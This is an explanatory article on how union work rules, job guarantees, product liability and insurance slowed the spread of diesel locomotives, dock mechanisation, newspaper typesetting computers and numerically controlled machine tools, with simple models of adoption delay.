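# How far labor agreements, product liability and insurance slowed industrial automation

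## How a new machine spreads, and how contracts, lawsuits and insurance can slow it

Industrial automation is the use of machines to do production work with little human control. Since the 1950s it has come to include numerically controlled machine tools, which cut metal by following coded instructions; industrial robots, which are reprogrammable arms that weld, paint and carry parts in factories; and automated vehicles, which drive themselves in at least some conditions without a person ready to take over. None of these spread quickly, and employers and economists have often blamed this partly on union contracts, injury lawsuits against machine makers, and insurance.

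Economists call the spread of a technology among those who could use it diffusion, and measure it as the share that has adopted the technology by a given year. The delay caused by a rule is the number of extra years it takes to reach a given share because of that rule. These delays also matter for artificial intelligence, because many forecasters assume that machines will take over a task as soon as they can do it more cheaply than people.

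### The S-shaped curve and the buying rule

A graph of adoption against time usually has the shape of a stretched S: a slow start, a steep middle and a long flattening. The classic case is seed corn. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, fitted a logistic curve to the share of American corn land under hybrid seed:

P(t) = K / (1 + e^−(a + bt))

P is the share at time t, counted from a date of origin, K is the ceiling at which the share levels off, and b is the slope, or speed. Griliches dated the origin in each of 132 districts to when hybrid seed reached 10% of the land (Stokey 2020, *Technology Diffusion*). This happened in 1935 in parts of Iowa and in 1949 in parts of Alabama, and farmers adopted the seed faster and more completely where it was more profitable. Diesel locomotives followed a similar path. American railways first used one in 1925, and diesels made up only about 10% of locomotives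 in 1945 but almost 90% ten years later.

The S-shaped adoption curve can arise without any obstruction. Hall and Khan (2003), in *Adoption of New Technology*, derive it from differences among users. If most users would gain a moderate amount from a machine, a few a great deal and a few very little, a steadily falling price brings in a few buyers first, then most users, then the rest. In a rival account, news of a technology spreads from neighbor to neighbor like an infection, which also produces an S-shaped curve. Both processes can operate together.

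The curve is based on a simple rule that a firm buys a machine when its yearly saving exceeds its yearly cost. The yearly cost consists of interest on the purchase price, wear, the fall in the machine's market price over the year, and running costs. For example, a hypothetical machine sells for $120,000. With interest at 5%, wear at 10% and an expected price fall of 10%, owning it costs about $30,000 a year. Power, upkeep and programming add $10,000, for a total of $40,000. If the machine does the work of two people who each earn $30,000 a year, it saves $60,000 and the firm buys it.

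Wages affect how fast a machine spreads as much as its price does. Stokey cites Manuelli and Seshadri's work on farm tractors, whose price fell most sharply before 1920, when few farmers bought them. Farm wages stayed roughly flat until the mid-1930s, and tractors spread fast as wages then climbed steeply until the end of the Second World War.

Firms may also put off buying a machine even after the saving exceeds the cost. Hall and Khan note that a buyer cannot recover most of what it spends on installation and training, so when demand or the technology's future is uncertain, it makes sense to wait for a comfortable margin. New machines ordinarily spread slowly, and any delay caused by a union or a court adds to that. The economist Edwin Mansfield followed twelve innovations in coal, steel, brewing and railways. According to Stokey, the time until half of the larger firms had adopted an innovation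 ranged from 0.9 to 15 years and averaged 7.8.

### Union contracts

A collective agreement is a contract between an employer and a union that sets pay, job rules and often the terms for new machines. A car maker's agreement might fix the hourly rate for welders and the notice they get before a robot arrives. In the United States, an employer may not modify any term of the contract without the union's consent, according to *Bargaining in good faith with employees' union representative*, a guide from the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency for private-sector labor relations. Even when an employer can make a business change on its own, it must bargain over the effects on workers.

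Unions won very different terms under this system. According to Kresge (2020), in *Union Collective Bargaining Agreement Strategies in Response to Technology*, some early provisions let the union keep a technology out altogether, but many more gave it notice, a seat on a committee, or protection of pay. Notice is the mildest of these. The hotel workers' union UNITE HERE won 165 days' notice from Marriott, which by itself can delay a machine for less than half a year.

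Work rules are contract terms that fix who may do which task and how many people must do it. The best-known one required American railways to carry a fireman on diesel locomotives, which had no fire to tend. Bridgman (2015), in *Competition, work rules and productivity*, models such a rule as a fixed quantity of labor that produces nothing. Output is y = An − κ, where n is the hours the firm pays for, A is output per useful hour, and κ is the output lost to idle hours. The firm must pay for κ/A hours before it makes its first unit. Rules that split work into narrow jobs have much the same effect. Minnesota iron mines once had nearly 30 classes of maintenance worker and needed at least one of each, however little ore they dug. In the invented example, a rule that keeps one of the two workers beside the machine cuts the saving to $30,000, and the firm does not buy it. If the rule keeps both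 workers, the machine saves no wages.

A job-security clause protects the pay or employment of workers displaced by a machine, for example by promising that no current employee will lose a job to automation. A seniority rule only determines who is laid off first. A Bureau of Labor Statistics (1972) study of large American agreements treated the two separately. The difference matters here because a no-layoff clause can postpone the labor savings from a machine for years, while a seniority rule does not reduce them.

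Suppose the clause covers everyone on the payroll when the parties sign it, 8% of workers leave each year, and the firm has no other vacancies to move people into. The firm replaces protected workers who leave with new workers, whom the clause does not cover. After t years the chance that a protected worker still holds a given job is 0.92^t, so the expected saving from the machine is $60,000 × (1 − 0.92^t). The saving reaches the $40,000 cost when 0.92^t falls to one third, after about 13 years.

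That figure is sensitive to the assumptions. It is an average over many such plants. In a single plant with one machine, both protected workers have to leave before the saving covers the cost, which takes about 18 years on average. If the machine's yearly cost falls by 10% a year while the firm waits, the expected saving exceeds it after only five and a half years. If the clause protects whoever holds the job on the day the machine arrives, the firm gains nothing by waiting for people to leave, because their replacements are protected too.

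In a large plant the clause hardly matters. With 1,000 workers and the same 8% turnover, a job opens every four or five days. The two displaced workers move into jobs the firm would have had to fill anyway, and within two weeks it gets the full saving. It could install 40 such machines a year without paying anyone to stand idle. This works only if displaced workers can do the open jobs and the contract allows them to, so narrow job classes can make the clause matter even in a large plant.

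### Lawsuits and insurance

Product liability is a maker's or seller's legal duty to pay for injuries that a defective product causes. *Products Liability* (Geistfeld 1997) describes two forms of this duty. Under negligence, the seller pays if it failed to take reasonable care, as when a maker leaves an affordable guard off a press and the press crushes someone's hand. Under strict liability, which American courts extended to defective products from the 1960s, the seller pays even if it took reasonable care. If a robot arm snaps because of a bad weld, its maker is liable however good the factory's inspections were. The injured person must still show a defect, though, and when the alleged defect is in the design, most courts in effect ask whether a reasonable alternative was available at reasonable cost, which is close to negligence.

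Workers injured in factories sue machine makers largely because of the workers' compensation bar, the rule that injured employees receive fixed benefits and generally cannot sue their employer. A press operator who loses a finger collects the set benefit, but to recover damages for the rest of her loss she has to sue the company that built the press.

Liability insurance pays the damages that a policyholder owes to others. A robot maker pays a yearly premium, and the insurer covers the damages the maker owes if a robot arm strikes a technician. Geistfeld notes that a standard policy covers injuries that occur during the policy year, but the lawsuit may end many years later, under rules that courts have changed since. Surveys of insurers show that they charge more than the expected damages because of this uncertainty. An insurance requirement is a legal minimum amount of coverage. For example,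 a law may allow driverless trucks on the road only if their operator holds several million dollars of coverage.

Sellers put these costs into the price. Geistfeld writes the full price of a product as P = p + s + r(s)L, where p is the cost of making it, s is the spending on safety, and r(s)L is the chance of injury times the loss. If buyers were also the victims and knew the risk, liability would only move the last term from a cost they already expected to bear into the purchase price, and would not change who buys. In a factory the victim is usually an employee, and the employer that buys the machine has been paying only the fixed benefits, so much of the higher price is a new cost to the employer.

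### Raising the cost or forbidding the machine

Some of these rules raise the cost of using a machine but still allow it. These cost-raising rules include insurance premiums, damages built into the machine's price, severance pay and minimum insurance cover. A blocking rule forbids the machine or requires a human beside it, whatever the cost.

The delay from a cost-raising rule follows from the buying rule. Let a machine cost C a year today, let that cost fall at a continuous rate g, and let the firm save S a year by using it. Without the rule the firm buys when C·e^(−gt) = S, that is, after ln(C/S)/g years. If the rule adds a fraction k to the cost, the firm buys when (1 + k)·C·e^(−gt) = S, after ln((1 + k)C/S)/g years. The difference is

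delay = ln(1 + k)/g

With k at 25% and cost falling 10% a year (a continuous rate of 0.105), the delay is about 2.1 years. The delay doesn't depend on C or S, so firms that would gain much wait as long as firms that would gain little, and a rule in force from the start moves the whole S-curve to the right without changing its shape. If cost falls only 2% a year, the same k causes a delay of 11 years.

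Liability would have to be heavy to cause even the shorter of these delays. If the hypothetical machine injures one person for every 500 sold, and each injury costs the maker $1 million, the maker adds $2,000 to the price. The yearly cost then rises by about $500, and the delay is six weeks. A delay of 2.1 years would require one such injury for every 25 machines sold.

The formula also applies to changes that speed up adoption. A union that wins its members a 15% wage premium raises the machine's saving by 15%, which brings the purchase forward by about 1.3 years. Because union pay can speed automation while union rules slow it, a union's net effect is hard to predict. Some costs also don't fall in proportion to the machine's price. A rule that adds a flat $35,000 a year will keep the machine out of any plant where it saves less than that each year, for as long as the rule lasts, which is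 close to blocking it outright.

An outright ban delays a machine's adoption from the date it would have become profitable until the ban ends, and no further fall in price shortens that delay. The ban causes no delay while nobody would buy the machine anyway. How long a ban lasts depends on bargaining and law. Labor agreements on American railways and airlines, for example, do not expire but only become open to change on a set date, according to the US National Mediation Board's *Definitions*.

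A firm can also try to pay a union to drop a ban, which would make the ban a cost like any other, but Bridgman's model gives reason to doubt that such deals are easy to reach. In the model, unions use idle labor to capture part of a firm's monopoly profit. The joint gain from trading the rule for cash is smallest where the rule lowers productivity most, so even a little friction in bargaining can prevent a deal. Competition does more to loosen the rules. After cheap Brazilian ore entered the American market, the Minnesota mines cut their maintenance job classes to fewer than ten. The model also implies that a law against new work rules could lead a union to resist the machine itself, because the union would no longer get those rules in exchange for accepting it.

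### How to infer a delay

Researchers cannot observe how automation would have spread without a given rule, but they can compare union plants to non-union plants, states with strict liability to states without it, one country to another, or an old forecast to what happened.

The main difficulty in measuring these effects is that unions and lawsuits are not randomly distributed. Unions are more common in large, high-wage plants, which automate first for other reasons, so a crude comparison can make unions appear to speed up automation. Lawsuits are more common with dangerous machines, which may sell badly because they are dangerous, and those poor sales can be mistaken for an effect of liability law.

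In comparisons of states, it can be hard to date a change in liability law. One study that Geistfeld reviews, on accident deaths in the home, used the year in which a state's highest court let people sue manufacturers they had not bought from directly. Courts had already allowed so many exceptions that the official ruling may have changed little. Other differences are even larger between countries than between states, so a delay of a few years due to labor law would be hard to detect. Stokey reports estimates by Comin and Hobijn for 15 technologies in 166 countries, in which countries took an average of 45 years to adopt a technology. Related work by the same economists found that richer, better-schooled and more open countries adopt sooner. When a machine spreads more slowly than forecast, the forecast may have overestimated the machine. Hall and Khan, following the economic historian Nathan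 Rosenberg, cite the poor performance of early versions as a recurring reason that new technologies spread slowly.

The better plant studies control for wages and size. Kelley and Brooks, in *External Learning Opportunities and the Diffusion of Process Innovations to Small Firms*, surveyed about 1,000 American metalworking plants in 1986 and 1987 and found that 57% had no programmable machine tool. Two thirds of those plants thought the payback was too slow to justify any investment. High wages and a large parent company strongly predicted adoption, but after controlling for both, a union made no statistically significant difference.

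The union coefficient, −0.22 with a standard error of 0.32, implies that the odds of adoption were about 20% lower in union plants. But it is compatible with anything from less than half the odds in nonunion plants to one and a half times those odds, so it does not establish that unions had no effect. The estimate also holds wages constant, so if unions raised wages, it leaves out any effect those higher wages might have had in speeding adoption.

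The estimate can be roughly converted into years, because on a logistic curve the logarithm of the odds of adoption rises by b each year. If programmable tools had been on course to spread from 10% to 90% of plants in 20 years, a pace chosen for illustration, b would be 0.22. The estimate would then equal a delay of about one year, with a margin of error running from a four-year delay to a head start of nearly two years.

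## Union contracts and new machines on railways, docks and newspapers, 1940s to 2025

Unions on American railways, docks and newspapers bargained over particular new machines, so one can compare when a contract provision was in force with when the machine became usable and when employers put it to full use, without a statistical comparison of union and non-union plants. In three of the four cases below, employers eventually got out of the restriction by paying the workers or through arbitration that Congress imposed. In the fourth, the ports of the East and Gulf Coasts, the restriction runs until 2030.

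### Firemen on diesel locomotives

The rule that kept a fireman on diesel locomotives dates from 1933, when the Brotherhood of Locomotive Firemen and Enginemen began to sign agreements with individual railways. In 1937 nearly all American railways signed the National Diesel Agreement, which required a fireman on practically every diesel, and a 1950 agreement continued similar terms. The D.C. Circuit recounts this history in *Brotherhood of Railroad Trainmen v. Akron & Barberton Belt Railroad Company* (1967). In 1947 the union had asked 160 railways for a second fireman on diesels in road service, according to the *Report to the President by the Emergency Board* (1949) by Emergency Board No. 70, which President Truman appointed to investigate the dispute.

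The rule did not noticeably slow the adoption of diesels. American railways bought 21,000 new locomotives between 1945 and 1955, and 95% of them were diesel-electric, according to The Henry Ford's museum article *Diesel-Electric Locomotives*. Steam engines needed firemen too, and even with a fireman aboard, diesels burned less fuel, needed less maintenance and did without coaling towers and water tanks. Without the rule, railways might have scrapped working steam engines somewhat sooner.

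The saving in crew wages came much later. In 1956 the railways proposed letting management decide where to use firemen, but withdrew the proposal and accepted a three-year moratorium. In 1959 they formally proposed removing firemen from freight and yard service. In 1962 a presidential commission recommended phasing out more than 40,000 of these jobs, according to Time's *Railroads*, but the union refused. In August 1963, with a national strike imminent, Congress sent the dispute to binding arbitration, the first it had imposed in peacetime, according to Time. The arbitrators found that almost all of the 33,000 firemen on freight and yard diesels were unnecessary.

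Their award let the railways eliminate 90% of the firemen's jobs, but only gradually. Firemen with more than ten years of active service kept a job until they retired or resigned. Those with two to ten years were entitled to a comparable job, and the rest received severance pay. By the time of the D.C. Circuit ruling in 1967, the railways had cut 18,000 firemen and paid about $36 million in separation benefits, or $2,000 per job. The judges also ruled that the new work rules outlived the two-year award, because railway work rules do not expire. The railways could therefore keep eliminating firemen's jobs under the same principle that had long protected them. However, the judges ruled that any run created after the award still needed a fireman.

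The wage saving therefore came at least eight years late, since the railways first asked for it in 1956 and the award took effect in 1964. Diesels became the majority of locomotives around 1950, which suggests a typical delay of about 14 years if the railways would have dropped the fireman as soon as they bought a diesel. *Report to the President by the Emergency Board* (1963), by Emergency Board No. 154, a panel appointed shortly before Congress acted, states that the railways had always accepted firemen on passenger diesels, where the cab held only two men. The railways also agreed that most of the fireman's work on freight diesels was necessary, including keeping a lookout on the left side and correcting engine faults, but argued that other crew members could do it. The railways' claim that make-work rules of all kinds cost them $500 million a year came from their own publicity campaign.

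The panel did not know what, if anything, the railways had received in return for the 1937 agreement. On the West Coast docks, the contract specified the price of removing a restriction.

### The West Coast longshore agreement of 1960

Before 1960, work rules on the Pacific docks limited how much cargo a crane could lift in one sling and fixed the size of work gangs. Some also led longshoremen to move the same cargo more than once. The Pacific Maritime Association (PMA), which represents the employers, and the longshore union, the ILWU, agreed to remove these restrictions. PMA's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960) allowed employers to use labor-saving devices and change methods of work, and barred rules that required "the hiring of unnecessary men."

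The basic gang for general cargo still had to include at least a winch driver, a hatch tender, two sling men and four men in the hold. An employer that brought machinery into the hold could remove one man for each machine driver it added, but had to keep the four men in the hold. The employer had to discuss staffing for new methods of work with the union first. If they disagreed, the employer could use its own staffing plan while the dispute continued.

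In return the employers agreed to pay $5 million a year for five and a half years into a fund that already held $1.5 million, for a total of $29 million. The fund guaranteed fully registered longshoremen and clerks pay for a set number of hours a week if the new methods reduced their work, but not if trade declined. It also paid for early pensions and other benefits. The agreement covered everyone on the full register in 1960 and excluded later recruits. It did not state how many people were on the register.

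The form of payment affects how fast machines spread. The employers owed the same $5 million whether they bought one forklift or a thousand, so the fund did not make any additional machine more expensive. If the money ran short, the benefits shrank. Under the job-security clause described earlier, by contrast, a firm keeps paying each worker its machines displace. The union also had a financial reason to honor the agreement, because a work stoppage that violated it could reduce the employers' payments by up to $13,650 a day.

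The employers' willingness to pay $29 million is good evidence that the old rules were costly to them, but neither the payment nor the contract shows how many years the rules had delayed any machine. The operating clauses mostly concern pallets and other unitized loads, which employers were already using in 1960. The buyout succeeded, and the trade has lasted in some form, although Bridgman's model gives reason to expect such buyouts to fail over small frictions. Today's contract guarantees a weekly income to registered workers who cannot find full-time work, including those affected by technology, according to a PMA fact sheet (2025). It also reserves maintenance of cargo-handling equipment for the union.

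### New York printers and the computer

Typesetters at New York newspapers used Linotype machines, which cast each line of text in metal. Computers and photocomposition, which sets type as photographic images, threatened most of their jobs. Their union, Typographical Union No. 6, led by Bertram Powers, went on strike in the winter of 1962–63. The strike shut seven newspapers for 114 days and helped put four of them out of business, according to Vanity Fair's *The Long Goodbye* (2012), which traces the conflict to new technology.

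The clearest case of a union delaying a particular machine is at the *New York Post*. Time's *Unions* reported that the paper had tried for weeks to install a typesetting computer. The union demanded half of the wage savings, and the publisher, Dorothy Schiff, gave up the computer, saying the paper's finances were too weak to afford the payment. If a computer's yearly cost falls by 10% a year and all its savings are in wages, giving up half of them has the same effect as doubling its cost, which delays the purchase by up to ln(2)/0.105, or 6.6 years.

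In the citywide settlement of July 29, 1974, the *New York Times*, the *Daily News* and other papers won the right to automate typesetting and in exchange guaranteed the jobs of 1,785 printers, 810 of them at the *Times*, according to *"The New York Times" and "NY Daily News" Introduce Typesetting Automation*, an entry on the History of Information website. Printers approved the eleven-year contract by 1,009 votes to 41, Time's *The Press* reported. The job guarantee was for life. A *Daily News* printer said in an account published by History Matters that the guarantee would outlast the contract and that management could introduce any automation it wanted, although the union kept some control over which work belonged to printers.

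The same printer said the union settled because the *Daily News* had kept publishing during the printers' strike that year. Members of other unions crossed the picket line, and some did the printers' work. He thought the printers might not get back to work there at all, and called the contract "kind of a miracle."

The *Times* printed its last Linotype issue on July 2, 1978, almost four years after it won the right to automate. The union's restriction cannot account for those four years, which were probably the time a large paper needed to change its production system. Between the end of the 1963 strike and the 1974 contract, the restriction delayed automation by at most eleven years, and probably by less, because the equipment was still developing. The *Daily News* printer said that even in 1974 the paper's machinery was limited in what it could do.

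Lifetime guarantees can also be expensive to end. About 90 Detroit newspaper printers still held similar guarantees after a strike that ended in 1997. According to their union, CWA, their new contract offered each of them $70,000 to retire early, or about $6.3 million if all had accepted, plus other benefits. The New York guarantees likewise protected people already in the trade. The historian Joshua Freeman concludes in *A Useful and Remunerative Job* (2021) that New York's unions had some success protecting their members' jobs, but less in preserving blue-collar jobs for later generations.

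### The East and Gulf Coast ports

Dockworkers on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts belong to the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), which bargains with the United States Maritime Alliance (USMX). The ILA represents about 45,000 dockworkers, according to the Journal of Commerce (2024). Its master contract covers 24,000 container workers at 14 ports, according to FreightWaves' *ILA, port employers sign historic 6-year contract*.

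This union also accepted a payment for new technology in 1960, but as a royalty. An arbitration panel ordered employers to pay between 35 cents and $1 a ton on containers that other workers had packed or unpacked away from the pier. USMX's *Master Contract* (2024) includes the award as an appendix and keeps three such royalties of $1 a ton in force. Unlike the fixed sum on the West Coast, a royalty adds to the cost of each container it covers, so it is a cost-raising rule.

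Later contracts restricted automation. The 2012 contract required a joint committee to review each automation project but banned no type of automation, according to an article on the logistics site Cello Square. The 2018 contract prohibited full automation and left partly automated equipment to bargaining. In October 2024 the union struck for three days at about three dozen ports. The two sides quickly agreed on wages but argued about automation until January 2025, and members then ratified the contract with 99% in favor, according to Maritime Professional's *U.S. Dockworkers Ratify New Six-year Contract*.

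The contract runs until September 30, 2030. Its main terms on technology are:

- Employers may not develop fully automated terminals or use fully automated container-handling equipment, meaning equipment "devoid of human interaction."
- They may not use remotely operated ship-to-shore cranes, the large cranes that load and unload vessels, at any port.
- Before buying any other new technology that affects jobs, an employer must complete a set procedure. Local negotiators have 120 days to agree on staffing and protections, a joint committee then has 30 days, and an arbitrator decides what is left. With 30 days to send the case to arbitration and 30 for the award, this takes up to 210 days plus the hearing.
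- New yard cranes that stack containers may be remotely operated, but a union operator must control the movement of the cargo. There must be at least one operator for each crane whenever trucks and ships are being served at the same time.
- An employer that installs technology in violation of these terms pays $10,000 a day, and the union may withhold labor if the employer will not acknowledge the violation.

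The first two terms are blocking rules. The third causes only a short delay, but it makes the employer wait until the dispute is over, which the 1960 West Coast agreement did not. The fourth allows the cranes but limits what they save. If a crane works 4,000 hours a year and one person could otherwise run four cranes, the rule costs about $190,000 per crane each year, before overtime and benefits. This estimate uses the $63 base rate that experienced workers will earn in the contract's last year.

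The wage increase, by contrast, gives employers a reason to automate sooner. The top base rate rises from $39 to $63 an hour, about a third more than the roughly $47 it would reach if it rose by 3% a year. For equipment that the contract allows and whose cost falls by 10% a year, the higher wage would bring a purchase forward by nearly three years.

It is difficult to say how long the ban on full automation has delayed ports, because nobody knows which ones would have automated without it. According to a source quoted in the Journal of Commerce, the 2024 dispute was mostly about rail-mounted gantry cranes, which stack containers more densely in the yard. The employers argued in USMX's *Port Modernization and Investment in Technology* (2024) that they wanted only equipment that earlier contracts already allowed. They said one terminal had installed modern cranes more than a decade earlier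 and nearly doubled its volume, from a previous limit of 775,000 containers a year. If all ports were allowed to use this equipment but only some had installed it, the ban cannot explain why the others had not. The review committee and the prospect of a dispute may have discouraged some of them. At Bayonne, New Jersey, for example, the union and a terminal went to arbitration over a safety button that truck drivers pressed.

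Besides union contracts, cost and volume could explain why a port has not automated. USMX's case for denser cranes rests on a shortage of land, which matters most at busy ports. Automation also has high fixed costs. In a hypothetical example, an automated yard that costs an additional $40 million a year and saves $50 of labor per container would save money only above 800,000 containers a year, so a smaller port would not buy it under any contract. On the West Coast, the employers wrote in a letter to the Port of Los Angeles, PMA (2019), that contracts have allowed automation at all 29 ports. A contractual ban therefore does not explain why a terminal there has not automated, although the pay guarantee and the reserved maintenance work may reduce the savings.

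### When unions oppose labor-saving machines

These conflicts are atypical of union responses to technology. A 1984 survey of 775 British plants found that 6% of union representatives strongly resisted technical change and 27% resisted it slightly, while the rest were in favor. In *Union Attitudes to Labor-Saving Innovation*, Dowrick and Spencer (1994) cite the survey and build a model to explain why union responses differ.

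The model starts from a union that values both higher wages and more jobs for its members. An innovation raises the amount of work each employee does, θ, which lowers the labor cost of a unit of work. The firm responds by producing more, but it needs fewer people for each unit. Which effect is larger depends on the elasticity of labor demand, η, the percentage by which the firm's demand for labor rises when the wage falls by 1%. With wages fixed, employment L changes according to

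dL/dθ = (L/θ)(η − 1)

If workers become 1% more productive and η is 2, the firm wants 2% more work done and employs about 1% more people. If η is 0.5, it wants only 0.5% more work done and employs about 0.5% fewer people. A union whose wage is fixed therefore favors the innovation only when η is above 1.

Whether a union opposes a new machine depends partly on whom it represents. A single firm that cuts its costs can take sales from its rivals, so its demand for labor is relatively elastic. An industry as a whole has fewer sales to gain, and six of the eight estimates of industry-level elasticity that Dowrick and Spencer cite are below 0.5. An industry-wide union also counts the jobs lost at rival firms, so it is more likely to object than a union at one company. Dowrick and Spencer expect the same of a union that covers one craft, because a firm cannot easily replace one craft's work with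 another's. Where each firm has its own union, opposition is more likely if there are few competitors.

Wage bargaining can change the result, since a union may accept fewer jobs in exchange for higher pay. When the model assumes linear demand, a union that maximizes its members' total gain over what they could earn elsewhere always benefits from innovation. A union opposes it only if it puts extra weight on jobs, as most studies find unions do. Bargaining strength has no systematic effect. Unemployment benefits and other insurance against lost income should make the union more willing to accept a machine.

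All four unions had the structure that predicts opposition in the model. The firemen and the printers each organized a single craft across many employers, and each longshore union bargained for a whole coast. All four had also won or fought over restrictions on labor-saving methods. This fits the theory, but the test is weak because none of the unions was confined to one company. The model is also based on innovations that make workers more productive, whereas the diesel locomotive and the typesetting computer each removed most of a craft's work. No plausible increase in train traffic or newspaper sales would have saved those jobs.

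The theory is weaker at explaining why resistance ended, because the unions' structure stayed the same. Insurance fits two of the cases, since the West Coast longshoremen gave up their rules for a pay guarantee and the printers gave up theirs for lifetime jobs. Both deals also included a binding promise about what members would receive after the machine arrived, which the model assumes is missing. Insurance does not explain the firemen's case. In 1963 the railways offered financial aid to men with less than ten years' seniority and proposed to let the other men's jobs disappear through retirement and promotion. The union still refused, possibly because the offer protected the current firemen but not the union, which would shrink as they retired.

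The printers' settlement probably owed as much to the *Daily News* publishing without them, which weakened their threat to strike. The two longshore unions are the hardest pair to explain with the theory. Their members do the same work and both unions bargain for a whole coast, yet one gave up its work rules for money in 1960 and the other has had a ban on full automation since 2018.

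## Numerically controlled machine tools, 1952 to the 1990s

In metalworking, thousands of plants, most of them without a union, each decided whether to buy numerically controlled tools, so the evidence about delay comes mainly from comparing plants. On the railways and at the ports, one or two contracts covered most of the industry, so researchers can compare the date of a restriction with the arrival of a machine.

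### From the Air Force to the microprocessor

A machine tool cuts or bends metal into shape. On a hand-operated lathe, a machinist reads an engineering drawing, clamps a steel bar so that it spins, and turns handwheels to move the cutter along it. Numerical control replaces the handwheels with motors driven by a control unit. A programmer works out from the drawing where the cutter must go and how fast, and writes this as a list of coded positions. The earliest machines read the list from punched paper tape, and later ones read it from magnetic tape or a computer. In the original American design, sensors measured the position of the cutting edge so that the control unit could correct errors, an arrangement called a closed loop.

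Engineers at the Servomechanisms Laboratory of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) built the first numerically controlled machine tool in 1952 under contract to the US Air Force. It made helicopter rotor parts that even skilled machinists could not easily cut precisely enough, according to Boustan, Choi and Clingingsmith (2022), in *Computerized Machine Tools and the Transformation of US Manufacturing*. The machine was far too expensive for ordinary firms. Toolmakers began selling numerically controlled machines in the later 1950s, mostly to aircraft companies. Much of these companies' revenue came from cost-plus contracts, under which the government pays a supplier's costs and adds a profit, so they had less reason than other firms to ask whether a machine would pay for itself.

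In the late 1960s, Japanese toolmakers developed much cheaper machines with support from their government. They designed them for Japan's many small and medium-sized metal shops, which could accept less precision. The machines used open-loop control, meaning they had no sensors to check that the tool had moved as instructed. At first they were not accurate enough for aircraft parts, but they suited other industries. In the mid-1970s, toolmakers replaced the control unit's special-purpose electronics with a microprocessor, and the technology became known as computer numerical control (CNC). The microprocessor lowered costs, made the machines more flexible and made closed-loop control cheap. American toolmakers were slower to adopt it. Japan became the largest producer of CNC lathes in 1975, and by 1981 it supplied more than 60% of the world market, compared with 10% for the United States.

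High prices explain much of the slow start. Tchijov (1987) estimated in *CIM Diffusion* that a numerically controlled lathe cost ten times as much as an ordinary one in the early 1970s, eight times as much in the early 1980s and four times as much in 1985. If the yearly cost of using the machine followed this ratio, it fell by about 2% a year in the 1970s and 13% a year in the early 1980s. By the formula ln(1 + k)/g, where k is the fractional increase in cost and g is the yearly rate of decline, a contract that added 10% to the cost would have delayed a purchase by about four years in the 1970s but only about eight months in the early 1980s. These figures are rough because Tchijov joined price series that do not fully match.

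### How fast the machines spread

In 1983, nearly three decades after numerically controlled machine tools came on the market, they made up only 4.7% of the machine tools installed in American metalworking, by Tchijov's count. They were 17.3% of the tools less than five years old and 0.8% of those at least twenty years old. Because machine tools last for decades, the installed share would have trailed well behind the share of new purchases even without resistance.

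Boustan and colleagues wanted a figure for every industry and year, which no survey provided. They therefore constructed a measure of each industry's exposure to CNC:

E(j,t) = Σ s(j,k) × c(k,t), summed over tool types k

Here s(j,k) is the share of tool type k in the value of industry j's machine tools in 1958, before numerical control had spread, and c(k,t) is the computer-controlled share of exports of that type from Japan, Germany and Italy, added up from 1971 to year t. If an industry's tools in 1958 were 60% lathes and 40% grinding machines by value, and computer-controlled models made up 50% of exported lathes and 10% of exported grinding machines, the industry's exposure would be 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 10%, or 34%.

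Boustan, Choi and Clingingsmith (2022) reported in an earlier version of their paper, *Automation After the Assembly Line*, that in the early 1970s exposure was below 5% in all seven metalworking industries studied. By 1990 it had reached nearly 40% in aircraft and about 25% in motor vehicles.

These percentages are much higher than a count of machines in use would give, because they leave out hand-operated tools that plants bought before 1971 and still used, and because they weight machines by value. Tchijov put the average price of a numerically controlled cutting machine at 13 times that of an ordinary one. At that ratio, if 4.7% of machines were numerically controlled, they would make up 39% of the value. The percentages do follow the relative pace of industries well. Their correlation with surveys of installed tools from 1973, 1978 and 1983 is 0.74, after adjusting for differences between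 industries and between years. The measure is based on foreign exports so that American firms' own demand for automation would not drive it.

Some kinds of machine tool were much harder to automate than others. Computer-controlled models made up half the value of Japan's lathe exports by 1976, but did not reach half for grinding machines until about 1992. Grinding machines were the most common machine tool in American metalworking, at about 23% of the total in 1983. In Germany, computer-controlled models passed half of boring-machine exports in 1980 and half of mechanical-press exports in 2010.

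Technical differences like these can easily look like the effect of a union. The motor vehicle industry had the highest union share of the seven industries at the outset, and its exposure to numerical control was at least ten years behind that of aircraft. Boustan and colleagues calculated this lag without using any information about unions. It reflects the tools that car plants used. They relied less on tools that were converted to numerical control early, such as lathes, and more on gear-cutting machines, which were converted late.

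### Noble's argument about control of the shop floor

The historian David Noble argued that labor conflict influenced manufacturers' choice of automatic machines. In the late 1940s, engineers at General Electric developed record-playback, an alternative to numerical control. A machinist cut the first part by hand while the equipment recorded the machine's movements on magnetic tape, and the machine then repeated them from the tape for every later part. The program thus came from the machinist's skill, whereas with numerical control engineers and programmers wrote it in an office.

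*Forces of Production* (Noble, 2011; first published in 1984) contends that record-playback was simpler and cheaper and could have served many ordinary shops. It gives several reasons why industry dropped it. The Air Force paid for a system that could make very complex parts, and the MIT engineers were drawn to a mathematical system that did not depend on a machinist. Managers, in Noble's account, wanted to decide how to cut a part and how fast, because workers who made those decisions could use their knowledge to control the pace of production.

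Noble's main example from the shop floor is General Electric's aircraft-engine plant in Lynn, Massachusetts, in the 1960s. The company and the union fought over pay for operators of the new machines. Managers considered the job less skilled because the program guided the cutter, while operators said they still had to catch errors and prevent scrap. The expensive machines produced less than the company had planned. In the late 1960s General Electric tried a pilot that gave a group of operators broader duties and more say over their work, but later ended it. Noble attributes the decision to managers' fear of losing authority, since the pilot had shown that the shop could run with less supervision.

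If Noble is right, labor conflict affected the spread of numerical control differently from the way it delayed automation on the railways and docks. Conflict with machinists would have made managers keener to automate, but it would also have favored an expensive design that small shops could not afford. Cheaper numerically controlled machines arrived only in the late 1960s, so if record-playback could have served ordinary shops from about 1950, the choice of design delayed automation in those shops by nearly twenty years. That would be longer than any delay researchers have traced to a union contract in metalworking. This estimate depends on how well record-playback would have worked, which nobody tested on a large scale.

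There are technical reasons to doubt Noble's argument. Record-playback could reproduce only what a machinist could cut by hand, and the Air Force needed parts that machinists could not easily make. The Japanese designs also count against the argument. Japanese toolmakers wanted a cheap machine for small shops, so they had good reason to revive record-playback if it was cheaper, but they kept the coded program and removed the sensors. A defender of Noble could reply that numerical control was easier to improve by the 1960s because it had already received more than a decade of research money.

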